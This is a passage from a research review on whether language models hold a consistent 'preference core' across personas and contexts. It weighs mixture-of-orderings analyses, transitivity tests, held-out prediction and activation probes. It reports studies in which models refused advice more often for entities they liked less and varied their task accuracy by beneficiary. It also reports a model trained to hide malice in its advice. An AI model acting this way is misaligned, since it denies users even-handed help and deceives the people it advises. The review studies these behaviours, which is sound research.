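Some components are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B has only one on the moral dilemmas, which favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. It correlates at 0.68 with the largest human component. The second human component is roughly the reverse, favoring doctors and executives. Since the human answers came from many people, the human components may reflect groups who disagree with each other. The two components of Gemma 3 12B match neither human component.

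Overall rankings can hide such differences. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings of the victims, even though some of their components differ. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have different overall rankings but some similar components.

### Components without values

The factual tasks show that a component need not be a set of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third of the 50 cities in two components, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its dominant component. Qwen 2.5 14B is similarly inconsistent about Louisville. City size is a matter of fact, so these differences are not evidence of several value systems. Chawla and colleagues call this inconsistency structured confusion, but they attribute the components in the subjective tasks to plural values.

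The statistics don't distinguish the two cases. OLMo 3 7B has an effective number of 4.86 on city populations and 2.43 on moral dilemmas, so the number alone doesn't indicate values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't independently validated the components, and suggest looking for them in the models' reasoning or internal activations.

### Predicting held-out pairs

A mixture has many more parameters than a single ordering, so a better fit could be overfitting. To check, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their choice rates. In most combinations of language model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as both single-ordering Bradley–Terry models, one with coin flips and one without. The prompts stayed the same, so this doesn't test prediction in new contexts.

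The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues explain this by saying that the models are nearly unimodal on jokes and city populations, but this conflicts with their own counts. They report that five of the seven models have more than one component on jokes. The average number of components is 2.31 for city populations and 2.36 for half-lives, yet of the two, only half-lives showed large gains. A high component count is evidently not enough for better predictions.

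### One ordering with uneven noise

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices. Their test supports this only if the noise has the same distribution for every option. They cite the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues as an example of the single-ordering approach. But that model gives each option its own noise variance, which is enough to break strong transitivity.

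Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The Thurstonian formula gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) \approx 1.00 \qquad P(B \text{ over } C) \approx 0.63 \qquad P(A \text{ over } C) \approx 0.75$$

The strong condition requires the last probability to be about 1. It fails because C is erratic, even though the means have only one ordering.

A mixture of three fixed orderings gives the same three probabilities if A is always above B and C comes last in 63% of answers, between A and B in 12%, and first in 25%. The effective number of orderings in this mixture is about 2.4, even though the model is unsure only about C. DeepSeek's treatment of Denver looks much like this. A Thurstonian model with separate variances is the obvious alternative to the mixture, but Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with Bradley–Terry models.

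They do note a related problem. They can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated between options. Suppose a model gives more weight to youth on some occasions than on others. The utilities of all the children then rise and fall together. This movement cancels out when the model compares two children, so the model can choose between them very consistently, but the movement adds noise when the model compares a child with an adult.

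The component counts also fit poorly with the violations of strong transitivity they are meant to explain. The mixture converged to one component in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, yet all eight violated strong transitivity. The clearest case is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had one of the largest excess shortfalls, 0.077, but an effective number of components of 1.00. On the same task, DeepSeek-R1 14B had a shortfall of only 0.021 and an effective number of 4.08.

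Finally, some components may reflect differences in context rather than separate orderings. The transitivity test held the prompt and the order of the options fixed. The mixture model has no term for either, and the researchers fitted it to counts pooled over all eight combinations of prompt and option order. If the comedian prompt changes which jokes a model picks, the mixture could represent that change as another component.

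Majority cycles are stronger evidence against a single ordering. In a Thurstonian model, the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle. This holds whatever the variances, and even if the normal noise is correlated. Other kinds of noise can produce a cycle. For example, if three dice have the faces (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7), the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. But the three dice have the same average, so a cycle of this kind needs options that are about equally good.

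### How often do choices really cycle?

In an early study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models available in October 2024 about five moral statements, such as one on whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each of 160 rounds offered 100 sets of five ratings, one for each statement, chosen so that moving one rating further in a given direction meant moving another less. When a model picks one set over another that was available, economists say it has revealed a preference for the first. A utility function can explain all of a model's choices only if these revealed preferences never form a cycle, so the study looked for cycles.

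Seror scored each model by how much one would have to relax this requirement to remove the cycles, then compared the score with those of 1,000 simulated models that chose at random. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of their random counterparts. About two would do so by chance, so there is some evidence of consistent choice, but most models were indistinguishable from random choice. The scores were also low, with the weakest of the seven at 0.333 on a scale where 1 means no cycles. Seror points out that the random selection of 100 options may have excluded a model's preferred answer and lowered its score.

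Seror estimated ideal answers to each statement for the same seven models, and the estimates were close to the middle of the rating scale. Random answers would probably produce similar estimates. Seror's "shared core" refers to similarity among these models, not to one model's consistency across contexts.

Newer models have a clearer structure. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. Each model read one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven moral principles, in all 21 possible pairs, and named the worse violation in each pair. Repeating this with six groups of sentences and both presentation orders gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so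 their rates contain no sampling error.

They compared every set with three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ordering that the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | One ordering that the model follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Random utility | Rates that some mixture of orderings can reproduce | 13 of 60 |

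Of the 60 sets, 24 fail the first standard, but a set fails if even one of its 35 triples cycles. The researchers list 39 cycling triples in all, about 1.9% of the 2,100. If the models had picked at random, about a quarter would cycle. Majority cycles are therefore rare, as Mazeika and colleagues also found for their largest models.

The third standard bears directly on the mixture hypothesis. Any ordering that puts $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also puts $x$ above $z$, so every mixture of orderings must satisfy

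$$p_{xy} + p_{yz} - p_{xz} \leq 1$$

Seven options impose further constraints, so Wasson and colleagues checked by computer whether each set could be a weighted average of the 5,040 possible orderings. The mixture Bradley–Terry model always produces such an average, however many components it has, so it can't exactly reproduce the 47 sets that failed. The Thurstonian example with uneven noise passes this test (1.00 + 0.63 − 0.75 = 0.88), so passing doesn't show that a model has several value systems.

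A model can also fail the random-utility standard despite having an almost perfect ordering. For example, a model that picks $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ 99% of the time, and $x$ over $z$ 97% of the time, exceeds the limit by 0.01. At least three of the eight sets that met the high-certainty standard failed the random-utility standard. A mixture of orderings can still approximate the choices in such sets well, and Chawla and colleagues claim only that a mixture predicts choices better than one ordering does.

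### What averaging does to real choices

Wasson and colleagues also averaged the 12 sets for each model. Four of the five models then met both the weak-utility and random-utility standards. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini met the random-utility standard after averaging, even though none of its 12 individual sets did.

The researchers call this order an artefact because each model's averaged ranking matched none of its rankings for individual sets of sentences. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in both presentation orders for the fourth set.

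Averaging had the opposite effect on Llama 4. None of its individual sets contained more than five cycling triples, but their average contained 11. This is an example of the voting paradox, although many of the averaged rates may be close to 0.5, where small differences decide the direction of the preference.

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and sentences. Some rankings almost completely reversed. This sensitivity to order also casts doubt on the sets that passed. If the pairs come from a fixed list, a model that always picks the first sentence will follow the list order perfectly and meet even the high-certainty standard without responding to the content.

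### Improvements that lower the win rate

A mixture of sensible orderings can explain a cycle, but it can't easily explain why a model would pick an option less often after the option improves. Ajayi and colleagues tested for this with their seven versions of each statement. Across 16 model configurations, the win rate never fell from one version to the next in an average of 59.5% of comparisons. The lowest figure was 10.1%, for a GLM-4.5 model without chat training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

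The models could usually tell which version was better. When two versions of a statement competed directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. This limits what a mixture can do. Write $T$ for a statement, $T^+$ for its improved version and $X$ for the alternative. An ordering can put $T$ above $X$ and $T^+$ below $X$ only if it also puts $T$ above $T^+$. For any mixture, therefore,

$$P(T \text{ over } X) - P(T^+ \text{ over } X) \leq P(T \text{ over } T^+)$$

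If a model prefers the worse version in about 3% of direct comparisons, the win rate can fall by at most three percentage points. With 20 answers, the smallest measurable fall is five points. Neighbouring versions are probably harder to tell apart than distant ones, so their limit may be somewhat higher. Some falls may also be due to chance, but the researchers set the sampling temperature to 0, which should make repeated answers mostly agree. Many of the falls probably come from the wording of particular versions, which neither a single ordering nor a mixture of orderings would explain.

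Despite these failures, the overall trend is strong. Ajayi and colleagues predicted held-out choices from the version number and the alternative. Given one trial in which the model picked the statement and one in which it didn't, their predictions ranked the first higher 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the version numbers. Letting models reason first raised the consistency of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but lowered that of the GLM-4.5 chat model from 79.5% to 70.7%.

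### What a core could mean under a mixture

Even if a model does mix several orderings, it could have a core. Let the weights depend on the context $c$ while the orderings stay the same:

$$p_{ijc} = \sum_k \pi_{kc}\, p_{ij}^{(k)}$$

The first possibility is that the weights on the orderings are the same in every context. The choice rates are then also the same, the fitted utilities agree, and factor analysis yields a single strong factor. Trhlik and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 between writing tasks, which is compatible with this. The core would describe the model's average behaviour accurately, but a single answer to a user could still come from a minority ordering.

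The second possibility is that one ordering is present in every context but its weight varies. Suppose the default Assistant follows the order A, B, C in 60% of its answers and C, A, B in the rest, while a villain persona follows the first order in 10% of its answers and the second in 90%. The Assistant then picks A over C 60% of the time, and the villain does so 10% of the time. The order A, B, C is present in both contexts, but calling it a core would be misleading without adding that the villain follows it in only 10% of its answers.

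A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by fitting one set of orderings to all contexts together and letting only the weights vary. Chawla and colleagues' data would allow a small version of this test, with their four prompts as the contexts.

Whether a model really switches between orderings is harder to establish. Chawla and colleagues put each comparison to the model separately, so their data contain only a choice rate for each pair. If a model adopts one ordering for a whole conversation, its answers to questions in that conversation should vary together, even when the questions have no options in common. Noise that affects each option independently would not produce this pattern, but correlated noise could, as could a model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

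## Does the estimated core predict choices in new contexts?

An estimated core is most useful if it describes contexts the analyst hasn't measured. A good fit to the measured contexts is weak evidence of this, because the analyst built the core from them. If an analyst averages standardised utilities from five uncorrelated contexts, the average still correlates with each of them at $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, because each contributes a fifth of its variance. Its expected correlation with a sixth unrelated context is zero.

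### Held-out tests from easy to hard

A held-out test is harder when the held-out data are less similar to the data used to estimate the core. "Leakage" here means information that can enter the prediction even if there is no shared core.

| Held out | What success shows | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of a question | Repeatability | Everything, including a habit of picking the first option |
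| Pairs | One set of utilities fits the context | Both options' utilities in that context, including its own effects on them ($s_{ic}$) |
| Options | The pattern extends to new options | Near-copies of the option elsewhere on the list |
| Paraphrases | Wording matters little | The persona, language and task |
| Personas or languages | The core extends to new contexts | Similar personas or languages among the training contexts |
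| Consequential behaviour | Preferences predict what the model does | Wording that repeats the original question |

Many high accuracy figures for fitted utilities, including those for Chawla and colleagues' mixtures, are for held-out pairs.

Holding out options takes more care. An option that appears in no context has no estimated core value, so the analyst must either predict one from the option's description or hold the option out only in the new context. Choosing the held-out options at random makes the test too easy. If a list includes an averted death in each of seven regions, holding out one region leaves six near-copies. Holding out whole topics, as Gilg and colleagues did in one of their tests, reduces this problem.

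The same applies to personas. GPT-4o's utilities as Bernie Sanders are nearly identical to its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, so predicting the Sanders utilities from a core that includes the Ocasio-Cortez ones provides almost no evidence that the core predicts choices in new contexts.

### Leaving out one context at a time

A full test would go as follows:

1. List the options and contexts before looking at any utilities. Group contexts that are likely to resemble each other, such as politicians from one party.
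2. Collect choices in every context, showing each pair in both orders. Split each context's choices into two halves, so that their agreement can serve as a measure of reliability.
3. Set aside one context and the rest of its group.
4. Using only the remaining contexts, choose the number of factors and estimate the loadings and core values. Fix the sign of the core here too.
5. Predict the choices in the context set aside, and score the predictions.
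6. Score simpler predictors on the same choices.
7. Return the group to the data and repeat with the next context.

The analyst should report the result for each context separately. Five contexts give only five results, however many choices are collected in each, and these results aren't independent because any two runs share most of their training data.

### Predictions with and without anchor choices

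Without data from the new context, an analyst can use the core values to predict which option the model will choose only by assuming that the new loading is positive. If the new context is a villain persona that reverses the ranking, these predictions would be worse than guessing.

A few anchor choices from the new context can reveal the sign. Suppose the choices follow

$$P(i \text{ over } j \text{ in } c) = \sigma\big(\lambda_c(\hat g_i - \hat g_j)\big)$$

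and the analyst asks about pairs whose core values differ by 2. The model picks the higher-valued option with probability 0.88 if the loading is 1, and 0.12 if it is −1. Each time the model picks that option, the odds in favour of the positive loading rise by a factor of about 7.4. Three such choices in a row raise them by a factor of about 400.

Estimating the size of the loading takes many more choices. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 would take around 240 choices if the true loading is 1. But the size affects only how confident the predictions are, not which option they favour.

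Prediction after anchoring is weaker evidence for a core than prediction before it, because it can succeed even when the new context has a negative loading. The analyst should therefore report accuracy before anchoring and the new context's loading, including its sign. The score should exclude the anchor choices, and the simpler predictors should get the same anchors.

### Three simpler predictors

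The default Assistant's utilities are the baseline. If they predict a new persona's choices as well as the core does, measuring the other contexts did not improve the prediction. The possible improvement is small when contexts are similar. If utilities from five writing tasks all correlate with one another at 0.96, the average of any four should correlate with the fifth at about 0.975. For a group of outcomes on which the tasks correlate at 0.88, it would be about 0.92. These small gains are another reason to test within groups of similar options.

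The plain average over the training contexts is harder to beat. In the earlier example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the factor scores should correlate at 0.75 with utilities in a new context whose loading is 0.8, and the plain average at 0.74. The factor model has a larger advantage if the training contexts include a villain, because it can reverse the villain's utilities, whereas in a plain average they cancel the others. If the factor scores don't beat the average, the factor model was unnecessary, but that isn't evidence against a core, because the average also estimates what the contexts share.

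The last baseline is a text-only predictor, which estimates from the options' descriptions how much people or other models generally like them. Almost any ranking puts curing a disease above nuclear war. A core that predicts no better than this baseline may be real, but it isn't specific to the model being studied. Gilg and colleagues used both the Assistant's utilities and a text encoder as baselines for predictions from a model's internal activations.

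A language model can seem to predict individual people's survey answers when it is mostly predicting which answers are popular. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined language models' predictions of how particular people would answer surveys. In one data set, the average prediction for each of 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with the average human answer, but the predictions explained only 4.4% of the variance in how individuals differed from those averages. In all four data sets, using the other participants' average answer as the prediction for each person was more accurate than using the language model.

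The same check works for a core. The analyst puts the core values, the utilities in the new context, and the text-only predictions on the same scale, subtracts the predictions from the other two, and correlates what is left.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect core can't predict the noise in the new context's utilities. Suppose the core correlates at 0.63 with those utilities, and that utilities from two halves of the choices correlate at 0.68. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the full set:

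$$\frac{2 \times 0.68}{1 + 0.68} = 0.81$$

So 81% of the variance is stable and 19% is noise. The highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach is $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. Dividing by this ceiling gives

$$\frac{0.63}{0.9} = 0.70$$

and squaring gives 0.49. The core therefore accounts for 49% of the stable variance, compared with 40% of the total variance. The other 51% comes from the context's own effects and from errors in the estimated core.

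This correction removes only the noise in the new context, whereas the earlier correction, for the correlation between two contexts, removed noise from both. Here the analyst is testing the estimated core itself, so errors in that estimate should lower its measured predictive accuracy.

The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimate is accurate, and an uncorrected position bias would inflate that estimate. Low reliability also makes the corrected correlation very uncertain. With a reliability of 0.1, an observed correlation of 0.3 would become 0.95.

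### From stated preferences to advice and performance

The most direct evidence on consequential behaviour comes from Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They tested five frontier models from two companies, but did not name the models or the type of entity compared. Each model compared 72 entities in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair with alternating order. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which in their version amount to a count of wins. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and these rankings correlated with the ratings at 0.91 to 0.92.

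The models could also sort the entities alphabetically almost without error, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so the models were not just repeating an arbitrary order.

The researchers then measured behaviour in separate conversations:

| Correlation with preferences | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
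| Suggested division of $100,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| More refusals to advise on less-preferred entities | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on a reading task | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| More refusals on that task for less-preferred entities | no refusals | no refusals | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

The correlations for advice are very high, but the questions are almost paraphrases of each other. The preference question asks which entity has the most positive impact on the world. One donation question asks where a lottery winner should give $1,000, and the other asks for larger amounts to go to more useful entities. A model that simply has consistent beliefs about impact would answer all three consistently.

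Refusals are further removed from the task used to measure the models' preferences. Slama and colleagues counted them by repeating each request for advice until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they liked less. When both entities ranked low, the increase in refusals was larger than the sum of the increases when only one did.

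Controversy could explain some of this. A divisive entity might rank low on impact and also make a model less likely to recommend it. In models C, D and E, the need to stay neutral accounted for 27–30% of refusals for the least-preferred quarter of entities and only 1–2% for the most-preferred quarter, which fits this explanation.

The reading task used yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity. Models B and C were significantly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred. Model D's accuracy was negatively correlated with its preference for the entity. This correlation narrowly missed the significance threshold set in advance, but it was significant on a second set of questions (−0.29). Models A and E showed no significant relationship.

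The effects were small even where the correlations were large. Model C's accuracy ranged from 88.9% for its least-preferred entities to 89.5% for its most-preferred ones. The correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy followed the ranking of entities, and averaging over 9,427 questions makes differences this small visible.

Slama and colleagues found no significant effects on longer tasks that required tools. They used 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 easier hacking challenges from Cybench. They compared only the five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, running each task five times for each entity. If the runs were independent and half of them succeeded, the standard error of the difference in success rate between the two groups would be about 2 percentage points on GAIA and 3.5 on Cybench, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ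 would be impossible to detect.

These null results are only weak evidence against a core. A model can prefer one charity to another and still answer a reading question correctly for both. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may override such preferences, or that the preferences are learned associations that have little influence on what the model does. They also used preferences from only two closely related questions, so their study doesn't test whether a core shared by many contexts would predict behaviour better.

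### From ratings to choices and free text

Changing the response format alters the context less than moving from preferences to task performance does. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 configurations of open-weight models, 15 of which had no chat training. For each situation, each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote a free-form answer. The 5,144 situations came from four collections and ranged from everyday dilemmas to decisions about deploying AI.

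Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher in about 73% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Because of this counting rule, a model that gives equal ratings in 30% of comparisons can score at most 85%. The relationship between ratings and choices was positive in every collection for all 17 configurations, and ten met every criterion the researchers had set in advance for coverage, significance and consistency.

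One of these criteria was that dropping any one collection must not reverse the average effect. Meeting it shows only that no single collection is responsible for the result. The check resembles leave-one-context-out testing, but it doesn't use three collections to predict choices in the fourth.

Ratings agreed less with free-text answers than with choices. The researchers scored each format on ten broad values, such as security and benevolence. The median correlation between the rankings of these values was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but 0.43 for ratings and free-text answers. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because automatic scorers often disagreed about individual texts. No configuration had enough usable scores in all four collections to meet the researchers' standard for this comparison.

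Models also usually preferred their own earlier free answer to the prewritten ones. Chetvergov and colleagues describe this as behavioural continuity, but a preference for familiar phrasing would produce the same result.

### From choice tasks to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* comes closer to a test in new contexts. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played three games with a scripted partner. The games involved contributing to a public good, paying to avoid a shared loss, and using a resource that could run out. The study describes preferences as weights on the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Such weights can predict choices between options that were not in the data used to fit them.

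When the models received no persona, their choices in 15 separate tasks suggested that they gave the partner's payoff roughly the same weight as their own, but in the games the estimated weight was close to zero. In the final round of every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted from the choice tasks.

The study predicted choices in one game from parameters estimated in another, with partial success and without using data from the new game. But those parameters come from a single game, not from a core shared by several. Some of them also measure habits, such as repeating the previous action, so preferences may not explain all of the success.

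Explicit instructions didn't make the weights constant either. For a persona told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.985 in the shared-loss game, 0.879 in the public-goods game and 0.423 in the resource game.

### New stories and new frames

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, changed the story around a task but kept the task's structure the same. Models investigated a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft, choosing at each step whether to read, talk, run a test or move. They were given ten personas, such as someone who prefers to learn through conversation. The story had similar effects in GPT-OSS-120B, released in 2025, as in the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

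For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona. A classifier trained to recognise the personas in one story identified them correctly in another 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

That figure may make the personas look less consistent than they were. If the computer story makes every persona read more, a classifier trained on another story can fail even though the differences between personas remain. A separate index measures consistency after removing these overall shifts. On this index, five of the ten personas had positive consistency in all three models, and the highest average was 0.44. Randomly relabelling the personas gave values above 0.33 in 5% of cases, so the evidence of consistency is modest for most of them.

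Wang and colleagues also report that selecting the three, five or seven most consistent of the ten personas raised recognition accuracy by 25.4, 12.0 and 3.0 percentage points. But having only three, five or seven options instead of ten would raise the accuracy of random guessing by 23.3, 10 and 4.3 points. If the classifier had to distinguish only the selected personas, most of the improvement comes from having fewer to choose from.

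The study made one successful prediction about a new context. Before running a fourth story, set in a kitchen, it predicted that GPT-4o would talk more than its average in the other three. Talking made up 21.3% of the model's actions in the kitchen story, compared with an average of 17.7% in the others. This confirms the direction of one tendency, but not a ranking of options. The study measures ways of acting rather than preferences over outcomes, but it suggests that researchers should test an estimated core on new personas and new tasks together.

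The way a prompt introduces a persona matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Some prompts only changed the language. Others also said that the user came from a particular country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how far answers moved from the model's plain English answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

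| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | 0.216 | 0.255 |

Forecasting also brought answers closest to those of real people in three of the four models. With GPT-5.4, it reduced the distance from human answers by 0.073, compared with 0.031 for the persona prompt. With Claude, both methods reduced it by 0.019.

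Wedgwood and colleagues were comparing models with humans, not looking for a core. But in all four models, the answers given under a persona were closer to the model's answers without one than its forecasts of the persona's choices were. This could mean that some of the default Assistant's preferences persist under a persona, or only that the persona instruction has a weaker effect than the request for a forecast. A held-out test could add forecasts as another baseline by asking the default Assistant which option the new persona would choose.

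### The full test remains to be done

We have found no study that estimates a core from several contexts of one model and then tests it against these baselines in a held-out context. Trhlik and colleagues studied five models in five contexts, so their data would allow a small version of this test, with 25 held-out results. Their rankings correlate at 0.96, so the core would almost certainly predict well over the full list of outcomes. Testing predictions within groups of outcomes, such as human life, would be more informative. The seven personas that Gilg and colleagues measured on 6,000 tasks would provide a much harder test. A core estimated from the other six would probably fail on the evil persona unless anchor choices showed whether that persona's preferences follow the core or reverse it.

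## Does the factor in choices match a direction inside the model?

A shared factor summarises choices but doesn't show how a model arrives at them. If the model is open, researchers can also examine its activations, the long list of numbers that represents each token and is updated layer by layer. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe features as directions in the space of these numbers. The further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

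A linear probe can find such a direction. Researchers record the activations $\mathbf{h}_{ic}$ for option $i$ in context $c$ and fit weights $\mathbf{w}$ so that the score $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_{ic}$ predicts the option's utility. They then test whether the direction affects the model's choices by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs.

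### The same evaluations or the same direction?

If one probe works under several personas, the model may store the same evaluations in every context:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_{ic} \approx g_i$$

Or it may use the same direction to express evaluations that change with the context:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_{ic} \approx u_{ic}$$

The difference is clearest for the villain persona that reverses the Assistant's ranking:

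| Task | Assistant's utility | Villain's utility | Villain's probe score if evaluations are the same | Villain's probe score if only the direction is the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort someone | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Sort a list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write an insult | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Only the first hypothesis describes a preference core. If it is true, the villain's activations still encode a high value for comforting someone, and some later step makes the model choose the insult. If the second is true, the personas represent value on the same scale but may have no preferences in common.

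### Predicting utilities from activations

Gilg and colleagues trained probes on the default Assistant in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed the models one task at a time and recorded the activations between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. On held-out tasks, the probe scores correlated with utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

A probe could reach such figures by recognising mathematics problems, if the model likes mathematics. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second predictor on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about but has no access to the model's activations. The probe was more accurate for both models, and the gap widened when the researchers held out whole topics. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the project, gives figures for Gemma with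 a smaller encoder. On held-out topics, the probe reached 0.82 and the encoder 0.35. A probe on Gemma without chat training reached 0.63. Much of the information that predicts the Assistant's preferences therefore exists before chat training.

The probe scores also change when the instructions change but the task stays the same. In one test, the prompt included a statement that the model hated cheese, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. Across such targeted tasks, the correlation between changes in probe score and changes in choice was 0.86. Another test compared two ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether the last sentence expressed a liking or a dislike for something. Among 50 tasks, the one matching that interest had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

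A predictor that takes only the task as input can't produce these results. The results favour the second hypothesis, because a stored evaluation of the cheese problem would not have changed.

### From the Assistant to other personas

The evil persona provides the sharpest test because its utilities correlate at about −0.15 with the Assistant's. If its activations contained the Assistant's evaluations unchanged, scores from a probe trained on the Assistant should also correlate slightly negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The correlation was instead 0.24, so the scores had moved towards the evil persona's preferences, but they accounted for only about 6% of the variance in its utilities.

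This figure may depend on details of the method. The earlier report used different tasks and a neighbouring token, and found −0.16 for a sadist with the same name, Damien Kross, and nearly the same description. A probe trained on a different villain predicted the sadist's utilities at 0.68.

Gilg and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each of their six personas and the Assistant, then applied it to the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the target persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44. With 2,000 training tasks in total, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

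The probes remained biased towards the persona used to train them. Among pairs that excluded the Assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the target persona's utilities but 0.67 with the training persona's. Part of each score therefore stays fixed when the persona changes, as the first hypothesis requires. But this fixed part depends on which persona supplied the training data, so it isn't a ranking that all the personas share. A probe trained on the mathematician may learn to give high scores to activations that represent proofs, which will be present whichever persona the model is playing.

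Gilg and colleagues argue that the bias rules out a probe that measures how good tasks are in general. They removed the target persona's utilities statistically, expecting this to remove any general goodness too, and the correlation with the training persona's utilities remained at 0.67. But this correction can leave some general goodness in. If any two personas' utilities correlated at 0.2 because of a shared ranking, and the probe measured that ranking perfectly, its scores would still correlate at 0.41 with the training persona's utilities after the correction. A better argument is that the corresponding correlation for the Assistant was only 0.29, since a purely shared ranking wouldn't favour the training persona.

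Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant persists underneath every persona. If it did, predictions would lean towards the Assistant's preferences whichever two personas were compared. They removed the utilities of both the training and the target persona from the predictions, then correlated the remainder with the utilities of each other persona. The Assistant had the second-highest correlation, behind the mathematician and about level with two other personas, so they found no special lean towards the Assistant. Only the evil persona had a negative correlation. A weak ranking shared by the other personas would produce much the same pattern, so the test is stronger evidence against a hidden Assistant than against a core of shared preferences.

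Results for personas trained into a model's weights are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the standard model beat the plain utility correlation for all 11 trained characters, although the researchers picked the best layer for each. For a character trained to hide malice in its advice, the utility correlation was −0.14 and the probe reached 0.25. But in a Qwen-3.5-122B model trained to be a sadist, probes barely transferred, scoring −0.10 from the Assistant to the sadist and 0.05 in the other direction. Probes trained and tested on the same character reached 0.94 and 0.71, so probes could read each set of preferences separately. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the larger model may keep its personas more separate.

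Gilg and colleagues made their abstract more cautious between versions. In an earlier version, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they write that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas they tested. Both phrases describe a shared way of representing preferences, and the personas may still have different preferences.

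### Evaluations that reverse with the role

If a direction expresses the current persona's evaluations, harmful requests should score below harmless ones for the Assistant and above them for the evil persona. Gilg and colleagues found a clear reversal only in Gemma, at the end of a reply they had written for the model in advance. At the end of the user's message in both models, and at the end of the reply in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse. The text encoder showed no reversal either, but it separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did at the end of the user's message, so telling the two apart isn't evidence of a preference.

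The scores also separated true statements from false ones, even though the probe was trained on choices between tasks. In Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones for the Assistant and 1.84 lower when the prompt described a compulsive liar.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found similar reversals in the same Gemma model. They trained probes on questions with no earlier conversation to find directions that separate factual from non-factual answers, and ethical from unethical ones. Then they told the model that it was opposite day and added a few examples of reversed answers. Both directions reversed for new questions.

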